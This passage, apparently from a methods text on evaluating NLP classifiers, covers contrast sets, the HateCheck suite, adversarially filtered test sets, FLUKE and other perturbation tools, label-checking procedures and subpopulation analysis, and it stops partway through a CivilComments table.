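A BERT classifier correctly labelled 93.8% of the original IMDb film reviews and 84.2% of 488 edited versions. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it labelled both reviews correctly, was 77.8%, so it failed 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the original and edited reviews, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%. If all three figures cover the same pairs, the classifier almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. There are only two labels and every edit reverses the correct one, so getting exactly one review wrong means giving both the same label. The edit therefore left the classifier's answer unchanged in nearly all the pairs it failed.

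People classified the edited reviews almost as accurately as the originals. Team members who had not written the examples scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

According to the paper, a contrast set of about 1,000 examples takes about a person-week. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. But the film reviews took about seven minutes each, as three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits of 588 reviews (100 of them outside the test set). At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take three working weeks.

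### HateCheck, a complete suite for one task

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) combines two general methods, CheckList and contrast sets, in a test suite for classifiers that detect hate speech. The paper defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

The team first collected 59 candidate functions, meaning kinds of text that a classifier should label correctly. These came from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained, for instance, that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, so the team added functions for this kind of counter-speech.

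They cut the list to 29 functions using two criteria. Each case had to make sense as a single English text, without images or a surrounding conversation, and have a clear gold label. The second criterion excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Eighteen of the functions cover forms of hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate. The team wrote each harmless case by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants".

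They produced 3,901 cases, averaging about nine words each. Most came from 460 templates, many with a gap for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators then labelled the cases, five to each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. They discarded the 22 cases with less agreement and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

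They tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT models trained on different collections of tweets. B-D learned from about 25,000 tweets and B-F from about 100,000, and only 5 to 6% of the tweets in either collection were hateful. Their held-out F1 scores, each on its own collection, were almost equal at 70.8 and 70.3. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. The table gives accuracy in percent:

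| Cases | B-D | B-F | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
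| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Template cases about women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Template cases about disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |

The first row is the least informative. Since 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a program that labelled everything hateful would score 68.8% and beat both BERT models. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labelled almost everything as non-hateful.

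B-D and B-F are more interesting, because their overall scores differ by only three points. B-D found more of the hate, but B-F raised fewer false alarms. B-D did far worse on cases about women, while B-F did far worse on cases about disabled people. B-D also labeled every reclaimed use of three slurs against gay people as hateful, but no reclaimed use of one common slur against women. It may have learned from its training tweets that abuse of women doesn't count as hate. The two models have the same design, and Röttger and colleagues take the differences as a sign of how much the training data matters, though the random seed may account for some of them.

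### HateCheck since 2021

These scores describe the products as they were almost six years ago. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses Perspective's shutdown. Researchers still use the test suite, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the format to Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Tagalog. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses the English cases to audit four current language models that companies offer online, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It notes that 132 of the templates, most of them about slurs, occur only for certain groups, which limits comparisons between groups.

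*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for each function for three somewhat older language models, none of them a moderation product, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 was wrong in 37% of cases of negated hate and Flan-T5 in 22%, whereas the BERT models and Perspective had been wrong in 87% or more. There was no such progress on counter-speech that quotes hate, where Llama-3 was wrong in 94% of cases, Flan-T5 in 85% and Mistral in 77%, compared with 84% for Perspective in 2020.

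*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati, et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Perspective and OpenAI's. Like HateCheck, it found that the services flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs too often, but it used other datasets, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

The services also still disagree with each other. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compares seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences and finds that they give the same sentence markedly different scores. Some of the sentences put a slur into a positive statement ("All [slur] are great people"). According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. It isn't obvious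 which approach is wrong. HateCheck's team left out cases without a clear answer, and a tester who includes them is measuring whether the classifier agrees with a policy.

### Choices for the writer

Perturbed examples can start from real test examples or from new sentences. An edited test example keeps the style and length of real text, and the original serves as the unperturbed version. New sentences are better for phenomena that are rare in the test set or that always occur there together with something else. But a classifier may fail on new sentences only because they differ from its training data.

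In CheckList, BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of real film-review sentences containing a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet BERT failed on 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", while RoBERTa failed on 7.2%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the templates isolate a skill that the real sentences don't test well. That is plausible, but the templates are about air travel and the classifiers were trained on film reviews, so the change of subject may have contributed to the failures. A writer can reduce this problem by pairing each new sentence with a near-identical one that has the opposite label, as HateCheck does.

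A small edit leaves fewer possible explanations for a change in the classifier's answer. But the edit has to be large enough to make the gold label clear, which can take several changes in a film review because reviews tend to express the same opinion more than once. In one IMDb review, Gardner and colleagues changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy". Either change alone would have left the review mixed and its label doubtful.

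**Who writes and who labels.** Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made a dataset also write its contrast sets, because it is hard to explain to crowd workers what the dataset is supposed to test. A writer who knows the intended answer is likely to miss other ways to read a sentence, so someone else should label the examples without seeing that answer.

Gardner and colleagues edited their examples without using a model, but they allow testing a few early edits on one to find out which phenomena are worth the effort, as long as this stays separate from writing the actual examples.

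### Why examples that fool one classifier make the comparison unfair

Keeping only the edits that make one classifier fail biases the comparison against that classifier. Suppose A and B each label 80% of 1,000 examples correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the 200 examples that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them and B still scores 80%, even though the two classifiers are equally accurate on the full set. Selecting by B's errors would reverse the result.

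Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used one model at a time as the adversary and set out to remove the examples that were easy for it. An algorithm called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the text, discarded the test examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until it was removing few further examples. The team then scored all 18 models on the remaining examples.

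On one large collection of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Some of this is expected, because a few examples can change the ranking when scores are close.

The bias against the adversary is harder to justify. When the tested model and the adversary started from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The team trained the two copies separately, so a tester can't avoid the problem by selecting examples that fool a retrained copy of A.

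Filtering with stronger adversaries also left more examples on which the human annotators had disagreed, so some of the "hard" examples may just have had doubtful labels.

Examples that people write to fool one model also seem to be harder for that model than for others. In the second and third rounds of the ANLI dataset, writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model. Most other models scored at about chance on these examples, but RoBERTa scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues draw only a cautious conclusion from this part of their study because few such datasets exist.

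Taking equal numbers of failures from each classifier understates the real difference between them, even though it seems fairer. Suppose A is right on 60% of examples and B on 80%, with unrelated errors. On a test set of 100 failures from each, A would get 60 of the 200 right (30%) and B would get 80 (40%), so the 20-point gap would shrink to 10. It is safer to choose the edits before running either classifier and to keep even those that fool neither.

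### Faults that enter with the edit

Even a tester who selects nothing can introduce a new cue while editing. If every added sentence begins with the same connecting phrase, that phrase appears in all the edited examples and none of the originals. Before choosing a phrase, the tester can search the training data for it and count the labels it occurs with. The tester can also use several connectors and score each one separately. A control edit can use the phrase in a sentence that contains no argument, such as "The school sells uniforms, and besides, it has a car park." If a classifier labels this sentence "argument", but not the same sentence with a plain "and", it is reacting to "besides".

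Cutting text can leave a fragment or change the meaning. If the tester removes the opening of "Crime is rising, and he doubts that prison deters it", the remainder may be "prison deters it", which lacks a capital letter, leaves "it" unexplained and turns a doubt into a claim. If many perturbed examples are fragments like this, the drop in performance partly measures how well a classifier handles fragments, which could easily differ between one trained on whole sentences and one trained on words. The tester should repair capitals, punctuation and pronouns, then give both versions to a reader who doesn't know which is the original. HateCheck's annotators could mark cases as unrealistic, and they marked only 23 of the 3,901, each by a single annotator.

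Finally, a test whose examples all have the same gold label, like T2 and T3, favours a classifier that tends to predict that label. The tester can correct for this by applying the same edit to examples with the other label. For example, a tester who adds a remark about the weather to "Uniforms force conformity" would also add it to "Our uniforms are blue".

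## Generating perturbations by rule or language model, and checking the labels

Editing a film review by hand takes about seven minutes, so a tester will rarely get beyond a few hundred examples. A program can edit thousands in seconds, applies an edit the same way every time, and can be run by other teams on their own data. But nobody reads the results. A person who edits a review also decides what its gold label should be afterwards, whereas a program relies on a general assumption, such as "typos don't change the sentiment", so some of its labels will be wrong.

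### Templates, rules and rewriting

Suppose a CheckList-style template is "The [noun] was unpredictable" and the intended label is "positive". The label is correct for "plot" and "ending", but "The sound was unpredictable" is a complaint. In a list of five nouns, one bad noun makes a fifth of the labels wrong. These errors are easy to find, because the tester only has to read the template once with each noun.

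Rules edit existing text, so their mistakes are more scattered:

- A typo rule replaces one letter, and "This film is not worth seeing" becomes "This film is now worth seeing".
- A name rule turns "worthy of Hitchcock" into "worthy of Ed Wood", a director famous for bad films.
- A negation rule inserts "not" and reverses the gold label. But "It was not long, but I loved it" is still positive, so the new label is wrong.

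*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collects 117 automatic edits and 23 filters for selecting subpopulations. Researchers contributed the code in return for co-authorship. Each edit has a tag for whether it preserves meaning, but people assigned these tags by judgement, without measurement.

The team also reported how many texts each edit changed. One edit changed only 1% of a set of film-review sentences, and the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. This is hardly evidence of robustness, because the other 99% of the sentences were identical before and after the edit. Testers should compute the drop in accuracy only on the examples that the edit changed.

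A language model can make edits that are hard to write as rules, such as making a sentence more casual, but it can also misread the text. For example, it might turn "I can't recommend this film highly enough", which is high praise, into "Can't really recommend this one". The new sentence is fluent, so someone skimming the results may not notice the mistake.

### FLUKE: 17 kinds of edit by one language model

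Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, used a language model to write the edits and people to check them. They gave GPT-4o randomly chosen test examples with an instruction for each of 17 types of variation. After discarding outputs that differed more than expected from the original, they paid online annotators to check the rest, four to each example. In the first stage, the annotators decided whether the text contained the intended edit and was still fluent. The table shows the share that passed:

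| Level | Type of variation | Example | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthography | Spelling, capitalization, punctuation | "fantastic" → "fantstic" | not reported |
| Word structure | Word with a prefix or suffix | "killed" → "assassinated" | 50% |
| | Compound word | "new" → "brand-new" | 61% |
| Syntax | Active to passive | "Billy beat Tommy" → "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 76% |
| | Swapped roles | "Bob sued Bill" → "Bill sued Bob" | 59% |
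| | Added "and" or "or" | "hunting" → "hunting and poaching" | 84% |
| Meaning | Replaced word (synonym, idiom, invented word) | "suspect" → "doubt" | 75% |
| | Negation | "afraid" → "not afraid" | 73% |
| Discourse | Connecting words | "when" → "after" | 63% |
| | Added evaluation | "turns her down" → "coldly turns her down" | 86% |
| Variety | Casual style | "a child suffer" → "a kid suffer" | 93% |
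| | Singapore English (Singlish) | "He would not say no" → "He dun wan say no" | 86% |
| Possible bias | Old-fashioned words | "badly" → "ill" | 80% |
| | Names and objects from other regions | "Anna" → "Dongxin" | 82% |
| | Longer or shorter text | "and it was swimming" → "swimming" | 72% |

In the second stage, annotators labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels, and the team discarded any example that an annotator marked "neutral" or "not sure". Negation changed the correct label in 53% of film-review sentences, so a rule that always reversed the label after a negation, or one that always kept it, would have been wrong about half the time.

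The team kept about 100 edited examples per type for each task. The annotation cost €7,233, or roughly one euro for each of the 6,800 examples in the four classification tasks. These tasks are to judge the sentiment of a film review, to decide whom a pronoun refers to, to detect whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts the earlier ones, and to find and classify names in a text. (The team also tested large language models on school mathematics and on following instructions.)

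The score is not the drop. For each of N pairs, let o be 1 if the model is right on the original and 0 if it is wrong, and let m be the same for the edited version. Then

U = (100/N) × Σ|m − o|,

which is the percentage of pairs in which the model gets exactly one version right. Five newly wrong and five newly correct answers in 100 pairs give a drop of 0 but a U of 10. Otmakhova and colleagues count the newly correct answers because they also show that the model depends on the wording. As with CheckList's invariance tests, a low U does not mean high accuracy.

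They trained three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) on each task and gave five large language models only instructions. These are the averages of U over all types of edit, where lower is more stable:

| Model | Sentiment | Pronouns | Contradiction | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.5 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| T5 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
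| Claude 3.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 13.0 |

The large models were generally more stable, but with many exceptions. Claude 3.5 was the least stable of all eight on sentiment. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason step by step before they answer, did well on sentiment and pronouns but were the least stable on names. Telling GPT-5 which edit it was about to see made no consistent difference. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so the scores don't cover current models.

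GPT-4o wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested. The team found no significant correlation between how well GPT-4o wrote each type of edit and how stable it was on that type. This doesn't fully rule out an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o could still handle its own phrasing more easily than another model's. A tester can avoid the problem by generating the edits with a model that is not part of the comparison.

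### Fluent edits and letter-level noise

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent edits generally do more damage than corrupted text. The table shows U for some of the edits, averaged over the eight models:

| Edit | Sentiment | Pronouns | Contradiction | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Capitalization | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| Punctuation | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
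| Active to passive | 6.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Casual style | 5.5 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Negation | 19.1 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 7.4 |

On the first three tasks, every fluent edit in the table did more damage than spelling mistakes, usually much more. The exception is the task of finding names, where capital letters are a strong clue. (The 8.8 for casual style on names may be wrong, because the three small models' published scores for style are identical to those for text length, which is probably a copying error.) Negation had the largest effect on sentiment and contradiction, but it often changes the correct answer, so it tests something different from a typo.

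Larger models seem more robust, particularly to surface noise. On the mathematics problems, U for spelling fell from 10 with the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 2 with the middle one, while U for negation fell only from 22 to 17. The largest model did no better than the middle one on either.

Dhole and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2021. On four classifiers, letter-level edits lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 31 points on average, compared with 2 to 6 points for edits that replaced words, though each letter-level average covered only one or two edits. The amount of editing probably explains much of the disagreement. FLUKE's spelling edits are minimal and barely noticeable. One NL-Augmenter edit, which replaces letters with similar-looking ones, lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 94% to 56%. FLUKE has the reverse imbalance, because a Singlish version changes far more of a sentence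 than a misspelling does. Neither study shows that one kind of edit is more harmful at equal strength.

### When two studies both test "typos"

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, points out that researchers usually program their own edits, so "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. FLUKE adds, omits or swaps letters. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, also replace and repeat them. Tran's software offers simple letter-level typos, typos modelled on keyboard slips and common misspellings, and typos written by a language model. If one paper reports a drop of 5 points for classifier A and another reports a drop of 8 points for classifier B, the difference may come entirely from the edits.

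Tran's remedy is a shared library of 68 edits, each with a fixed name and definition. Except for those that use a language model, the edits always produce the same output for the same text, settings and random seed. A single study comparing two classifiers only needs to save the edited examples and run both classifiers on the same file. Publishing that file lets others add a third classifier to the comparison later.

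Tran also measured how well each edit preserves meaning. He or she used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts, three times each. Tran combined the model's verdict with the edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed, because an edit can preserve meaning simply by changing very little.

The judge found the meaning unchanged in every pair with formatting changes, but in only 74% of pairs with word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. On average, it found the meaning unchanged in 67% of pairs for edits meant to preserve meaning and 15% for a control group of edits that change the content. The procedure also revealed two bugs in the software.

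These rates are only a demonstration, because Tran used six source texts and no human judges. A language model may also misjudge a text because of the noise it is supposed to assess. In one published example, "What is the capital of France" became a question starting "Why did the capital of France", and the judge accepted it. The paper prints only the start of the new question, but it does not look equivalent.

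An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its label. "The acting is superb" and "The script is superb" differ in meaning, but both are positive. When the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, however, a slight change in meaning can reverse the label. The judge's verdict therefore helps find bad edits, but people still have to check the labels.

### Several edits at once

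A hurried message may contain typos, missing punctuation and contractions together. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) combined synonym, typo, contraction and punctuation edits on 1,000 pairs of Quora questions. With zero to five edits of each of the four types, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and the team ran a RoBERTa classifier on all of them.

They looked for combinations of edits that do a lot of damage while keeping the text close to the original. A combination is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well on both counts and better on one. When they measured closeness by shared character sequences, 13 combinations qualified, and 11 of them used two or more types of edit. When they used a language model's representations of the text instead, 12 qualified and 10 used two or more types, so testing one type at a time would have missed most of the Pareto-optimal combinations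 under either measure.

Pairs of edit types are the most productive. Only 170 of the 1,296 combinations use one or two types, but they include 9 of the 13 best trade-offs by the first measure and 9 of the 12 by the second. Nearly half of all combinations use all four types, and these include only two of the best trade-offs by either measure. A tester with limited time can therefore start with single types and pairs.

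TESTNAV searches for such combinations without running them all. On the Quora questions, a simpler genetic algorithm found them sooner, and a classifier this small can run on every combination anyway. The edits also have to be applied in a fixed order. In Tran's example, "hello world" becomes "HelloWorld" if the program capitalizes the words before joining them, but not if it joins them first.

Arif and colleagues report no human check of the labels, and combining edits makes such a check more important. If each of four edits independently spoils 5% of the labels, about 19% of the examples with all four edits will have a label spoiled by at least one of them. A search for combinations that hurt a classifier will also tend to pick ones with many wrong labels, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. Choosing combinations because they hurt one classifier is also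 no fairer to that classifier than choosing individual examples for the same reason.

### How often automatic edits are invalid

Chen and colleagues hired annotators to judge edits made by three adversarial attack methods. The annotators judged only 25.5% of the edits valid for a method that replaces words with a language model's suggestions, 20.0% for synonym replacement and 31.5% for typos. In one example, an attack changed "I love the way that it took chances" to "I hate the way that it took chances", but the label stayed "positive". The paper cites Morris and colleagues (2020) among earlier studies that found many such cases.

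These rates are so low partly because an attack keeps only the edits that change the classifier's answer. Suppose a program makes 1,000 edits, and 100 of them change the correct answer. A good classifier changes its answer on those 100 and makes, say, 40 mistakes on the rest. The attack counts all 140 as successes, so 71% of its successes are invalid. An ordinary perturbation test keeps all 1,000 edits, so only 10% of its examples are invalid.

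FLUKE gives a better idea of the rates for ordinary edits. Its annotators rejected between 7% and 50% of the texts, depending on the type of edit, and between 14% and 28% for most types. Many of the rejected texts were only clumsy or lacked the intended edit, so the share with a wrong label would have been lower.

Some software discards edited texts whose similarity to the original falls below a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues object that this removes misspelled sentences that people can easily read. They prefer to give more weight to small edits, which their annotators more often found valid. But even a small edit can make the label wrong, as when "not" becomes "now", so a tester needs people to check the labels.

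### A procedure for checking the labels

1. Mix the edited examples with unedited ones in random order, and hide the gold labels. The unedited examples show how often the labels were doubtful before anyone edited them.
2. Have at least two people label each example independently, with "unclear" as an option. A third person can settle disagreements.
3. Report how often the first two agreed, before any discussion.
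4. Discard an example if the text is unreadable, if the majority answers "unclear", or if there is no majority. If the majority gives a clear label that differs from the intended one, correct the label in a label-changing test and discard the example in a label-preserving test. Always remove the original along with its edited version, so that the before-set and after-set still match.
5. Report the share discarded for each type of edit.

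The tester should set these rules before running either classifier. Otherwise, they may be tempted to look for faults only in the examples that their favoured classifier got wrong.

The agreement figure needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of examples on which two people agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of the examples and each answers "positive" half the time, Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each answers "positive" 90% of the time, Pₑ is 0.82 and κ is 0.44. Kappa can therefore be low even when people rarely disagree if nearly all examples in a set have the same label, as in T2 or T3, so it is best to report the plain percentage as well.

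Discarding failed edits limits the results to the edits that worked. FLUKE, for example, kept only half of its edits that add a prefix or suffix. If one type of edit loses 50% of its examples and another loses 7%, readers need to know this before comparing the drops in performance.

A tester who can't check all 10,000 edited examples can check a random sample of each type. If a sample of 100 has no wrong labels, the true rate of wrong labels could still be as high as about 3%.

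### What wrong labels do to a comparison

If 10% of the labels in the after-set are wrong, a classifier that is always right scores 100% on the before-set and 90% on the after-set, a 10-point drop caused entirely by the wrong labels.

One might hope that wrong labels hurt both classifiers equally and so cancel out in the difference in drops. They don't. Let a be a classifier's true accuracy on the after-set and e the share of wrong labels. If there are only two labels, and the classifier is right equally often on examples with correct and wrong labels, its measured accuracy is

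a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term accounts for mistakes on wrongly labelled examples, which are counted as correct. The measured accuracy is lower than the true one by e(2a − 1), so more accurate classifiers lose more. With 10% wrong labels, the loss is 10 points for a perfect classifier, 8 for one that is right 90% of the time, and nothing for one that guesses.

The table compares classifier A with two possible versions of a weaker classifier B. All labels in the before-set are correct, but 10% of those in the after-set are wrong because the edit changed the correct answer and the program kept the old label.

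| Classifier | Before-set | After-set: true → measured | True drop | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaffected by the edit | 90% | 90% → 82% | 0 | 8 |
| B, slightly confused by the edit | 70% | 67% → 63.6% | 3 | 6.4 |
| B, ignores the edit entirely | 70% | 66% → 70% | 4 | 0 |

A is more robust than either version of B, but the measured drops suggest the reverse. The last row is the worst case, because this version of B gives the same answer before and after every edit, even when "not" has become "now". With the outdated labels, its score doesn't drop, while A is marked wrong when it correctly changes its answer.

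Rates of this size do occur. In a sample of Naik and colleagues' pairs of opposites, 14% of the labels were not confirmed. When the two classifiers' drops differ by two or three points, a few percent of wrong labels can change which one looks more robust.

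## Testing on subpopulations of existing data

Editing a text can make its gold label wrong, and even a careful edit may produce text that nobody would write. Subpopulation tests use unedited texts, so they avoid both problems, although the original labels may still contain mistakes. But the results are harder to explain because real groups of texts differ in many ways at once.

### Choosing the groups

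Almost any property can define a group, so the tester needs a reason to expect that the two classifiers differ on it.

Some groups come from information stored with the text, such as its date, author or source. If classifier A was trained on reviews written before 2015 and classifier B on reviews from all years, A should lose more accuracy on recent reviews. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) groups HuffPost headlines by year to test classifiers that sort them into news categories, and reports the accuracy for the worst year. The source can matter too. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a paper on toxic language, accuracy was 20% higher on text generated by GPT-3 than on text written by people.

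Subpopulations defined by linguistic features such as length, negation or a particular word are useful when the classifiers process text differently. If A reads only the first 64 tokens of a text and B reads all of it, A should do worse on long texts, especially those whose verdict comes at the end.

For classifiers that detect toxic comments, testers often choose comments that mention an identity group. Suppose most of the comments mentioning gay people in A's training data are insults, whereas B's developers added harmless ones. A should then raise more false alarms than B on harmless comments about gay people. A word list will miss some of these comments, so Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people label the identities, who could recognize phrases like "same-sex marriage" and "people who do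 not believe in any god". Results for comments *about* Muslims may not hold for comments *by* Muslims.

Grouping test examples by their similarity to the training data is sensible if the tester suspects that A has memorized more than B, because A's accuracy should then depend more than B's on whether the training data contains a similar example. There is some evidence that gaps in the training data affect accuracy. *AIA²* (2026) generated extra training texts for combinations of subgroup and label that had too few. Accuracy tended to rise most where the shortage had shrunk most, with a rank correlation of about 0.70 on each of two datasets.

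The tester should choose the groups before looking at the scores, for the same reason as when choosing edits. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026), a study of language models' answers to questions, is explicit about this. Its 24 groups reflect different ways to phrase the same question, and the researchers chose them for their relevance to the task.

### How the mix of groups can reverse a ranking

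Suppose A labels 90% of short texts and 70% of long texts correctly, while B scores 88% and 74%. If q is the share of long texts in the test set, A's overall accuracy is 90(1 − q) + 70q, and B's is 88(1 − q) + 74q.

| Share of long texts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.0% | 86.6% |
| One third | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 81.0% |

Classifier A has higher overall accuracy than B when long texts are rare, but lower accuracy when they make up more than a third of the test set. Two teams could therefore test the same classifiers on random samples from different websites and reach opposite conclusions. It is best to report accuracy for each group, and to calculate an overall figure only for the mix of texts that the classifier will be used on.

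A loses 20 points on long texts and B loses 14, and these losses don't depend on the mix. They suggest that B is more robust to length, but this could still be wrong.

### When long texts differ in more than length

Long texts may also cover different topics, be harder for people to judge, or have a different mix of labels. This is confounding, where the feature that defines the group occurs together with another feature that may be the real cause of a difference in performance.

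Label mix alone could produce all the figures in the example. Suppose the texts are reviews, and five in six short ones are positive but only one in six long ones. People who dislike something often explain why at length. Suppose also that length has no effect on either classifier:

| Classifier | Positive reviews, any length | Negative reviews, any length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 65.0% |
| B | 91.5% | 70.5% |

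A scores (5 × 95 + 65)/6 = 90% on short reviews and (95 + 5 × 65)/6 = 70% on long ones. The same calculation gives B 88% and 74%. B does better on long reviews only because it is better at negative ones. Reporting accuracy by label is enough to show this, because each classifier would score the same on short and long reviews with the same label.

**Matching** deals with several confounders at once. The tester pairs each long review with a short one that has the same label and topic, and perhaps the same year, and discards reviews without a match. The two groups then differ less in everything except length. Matching on more properties leaves fewer pairs, and the long reviews that remain may no longer be typical of long reviews in general.

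**Regression** keeps all the data. Let P be the probability of a correct answer, L = 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one, and C = 1 for classifier B and 0 for A. A logistic regression fits

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂C + β₃(L × C).

The last term, called an interaction, measures whether length affects the two classifiers differently. With the figures above, β₃ is about 0.40. Length cuts A's odds of a correct answer from 9 to 2.3 and B's from 7.3 to 2.8, so B keeps about 1.5 times as large a share of its odds, and 1.5 is e to the power of 0.40. The tester can now add a term for the label and another for label × C. In the invented case, β₃ then falls to zero, because the classifiers only differ in how they handle the labels. Leaving out label × C is an easy mistake, and the length interaction would then absorb some of the difference that belongs to the label. (Each text appears twice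 in this regression, once per classifier, and the error estimates have to allow for that.)

Matching and regression correct only for recorded properties. If long reviews contain more sarcasm but nobody has labelled it, neither method will correct for it. A tester can also correct for too much. Long reviews often mix praise with criticism, so correcting for mixed opinions removes part of the difficulty that length causes.

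Difficulty is the hardest confounder to measure. One way to measure it is to add examples of the group to the training data and see how much of the gap closes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, reports such a test for a model that finds ears of wheat in photographs. The model's accuracy was 49.6% on pictures from continents it had not seen in training. When the researchers moved half of the test pictures into the training set, keeping that set the same size, accuracy on the other half rose to 63.3%. Accuracy on one set of pictures from Kansas rose from 48.9% to 73.3%, so the main problem there had been unfamiliarity. Accuracy on a set from Arizona rose from 17.9% to only 48.9%, probably because the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the ears. Researchers could test two text classifiers the same way by retraining both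 with examples from the group.

### What a correlation near zero can miss

In T4 to T6, Kamp and colleagues correlated correct answers with a property of each sentence, and none of the nine correlations exceeded 0.07 in absolute value. Correlations this small don't rule out a large effect on a small group. If 1% of the texts in the example are long, and A's accuracy is 20 points lower on them, the correlation between length and A's correct answers is −0.07. With the same drop in accuracy, the correlation is −0.25 if half the texts are long.

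A correlation also measures only linear trends. A classifier that scores 60% on the shortest third of texts, 90% on the middle third and 60% on the longest has a serious problem with length, but the correlation between length and accuracy can be zero because the rise from short to middle texts cancels out the fall from middle to long ones.

T4 to T6 also use only mixed sentences, so T6 leaves out sentences that consist entirely of argument. A greater limitation is that all the test sentences have the same gold label. A classifier that is more likely to predict "argument" when a sentence resembles its training data would be more accurate on the sentences in T4, but less accurate on similar sentences without an argument, which the tests don't include.

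Most of these problems would show up in a graph. The tester divides the texts into perhaps five bands by length or similarity, then plots each classifier's accuracy in each band, with a separate line for each gold label. The tester can also use the regression here, entering the property as a number and adding a squared term in case the relationship is curved.

### Worst-group accuracy and toxic comments

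Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy across a set of groups. The best-known text dataset for measuring it is the *WILDS* version of CivilComments, which has about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic. Other workers marked whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

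The split by label is necessary because accuracy alone does not show which kind of error a classifier makes. A classifier could have 80% accuracy on comments about each of two religions while flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

The team compared a classifier with standard training to one that saw equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. These are the averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

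| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
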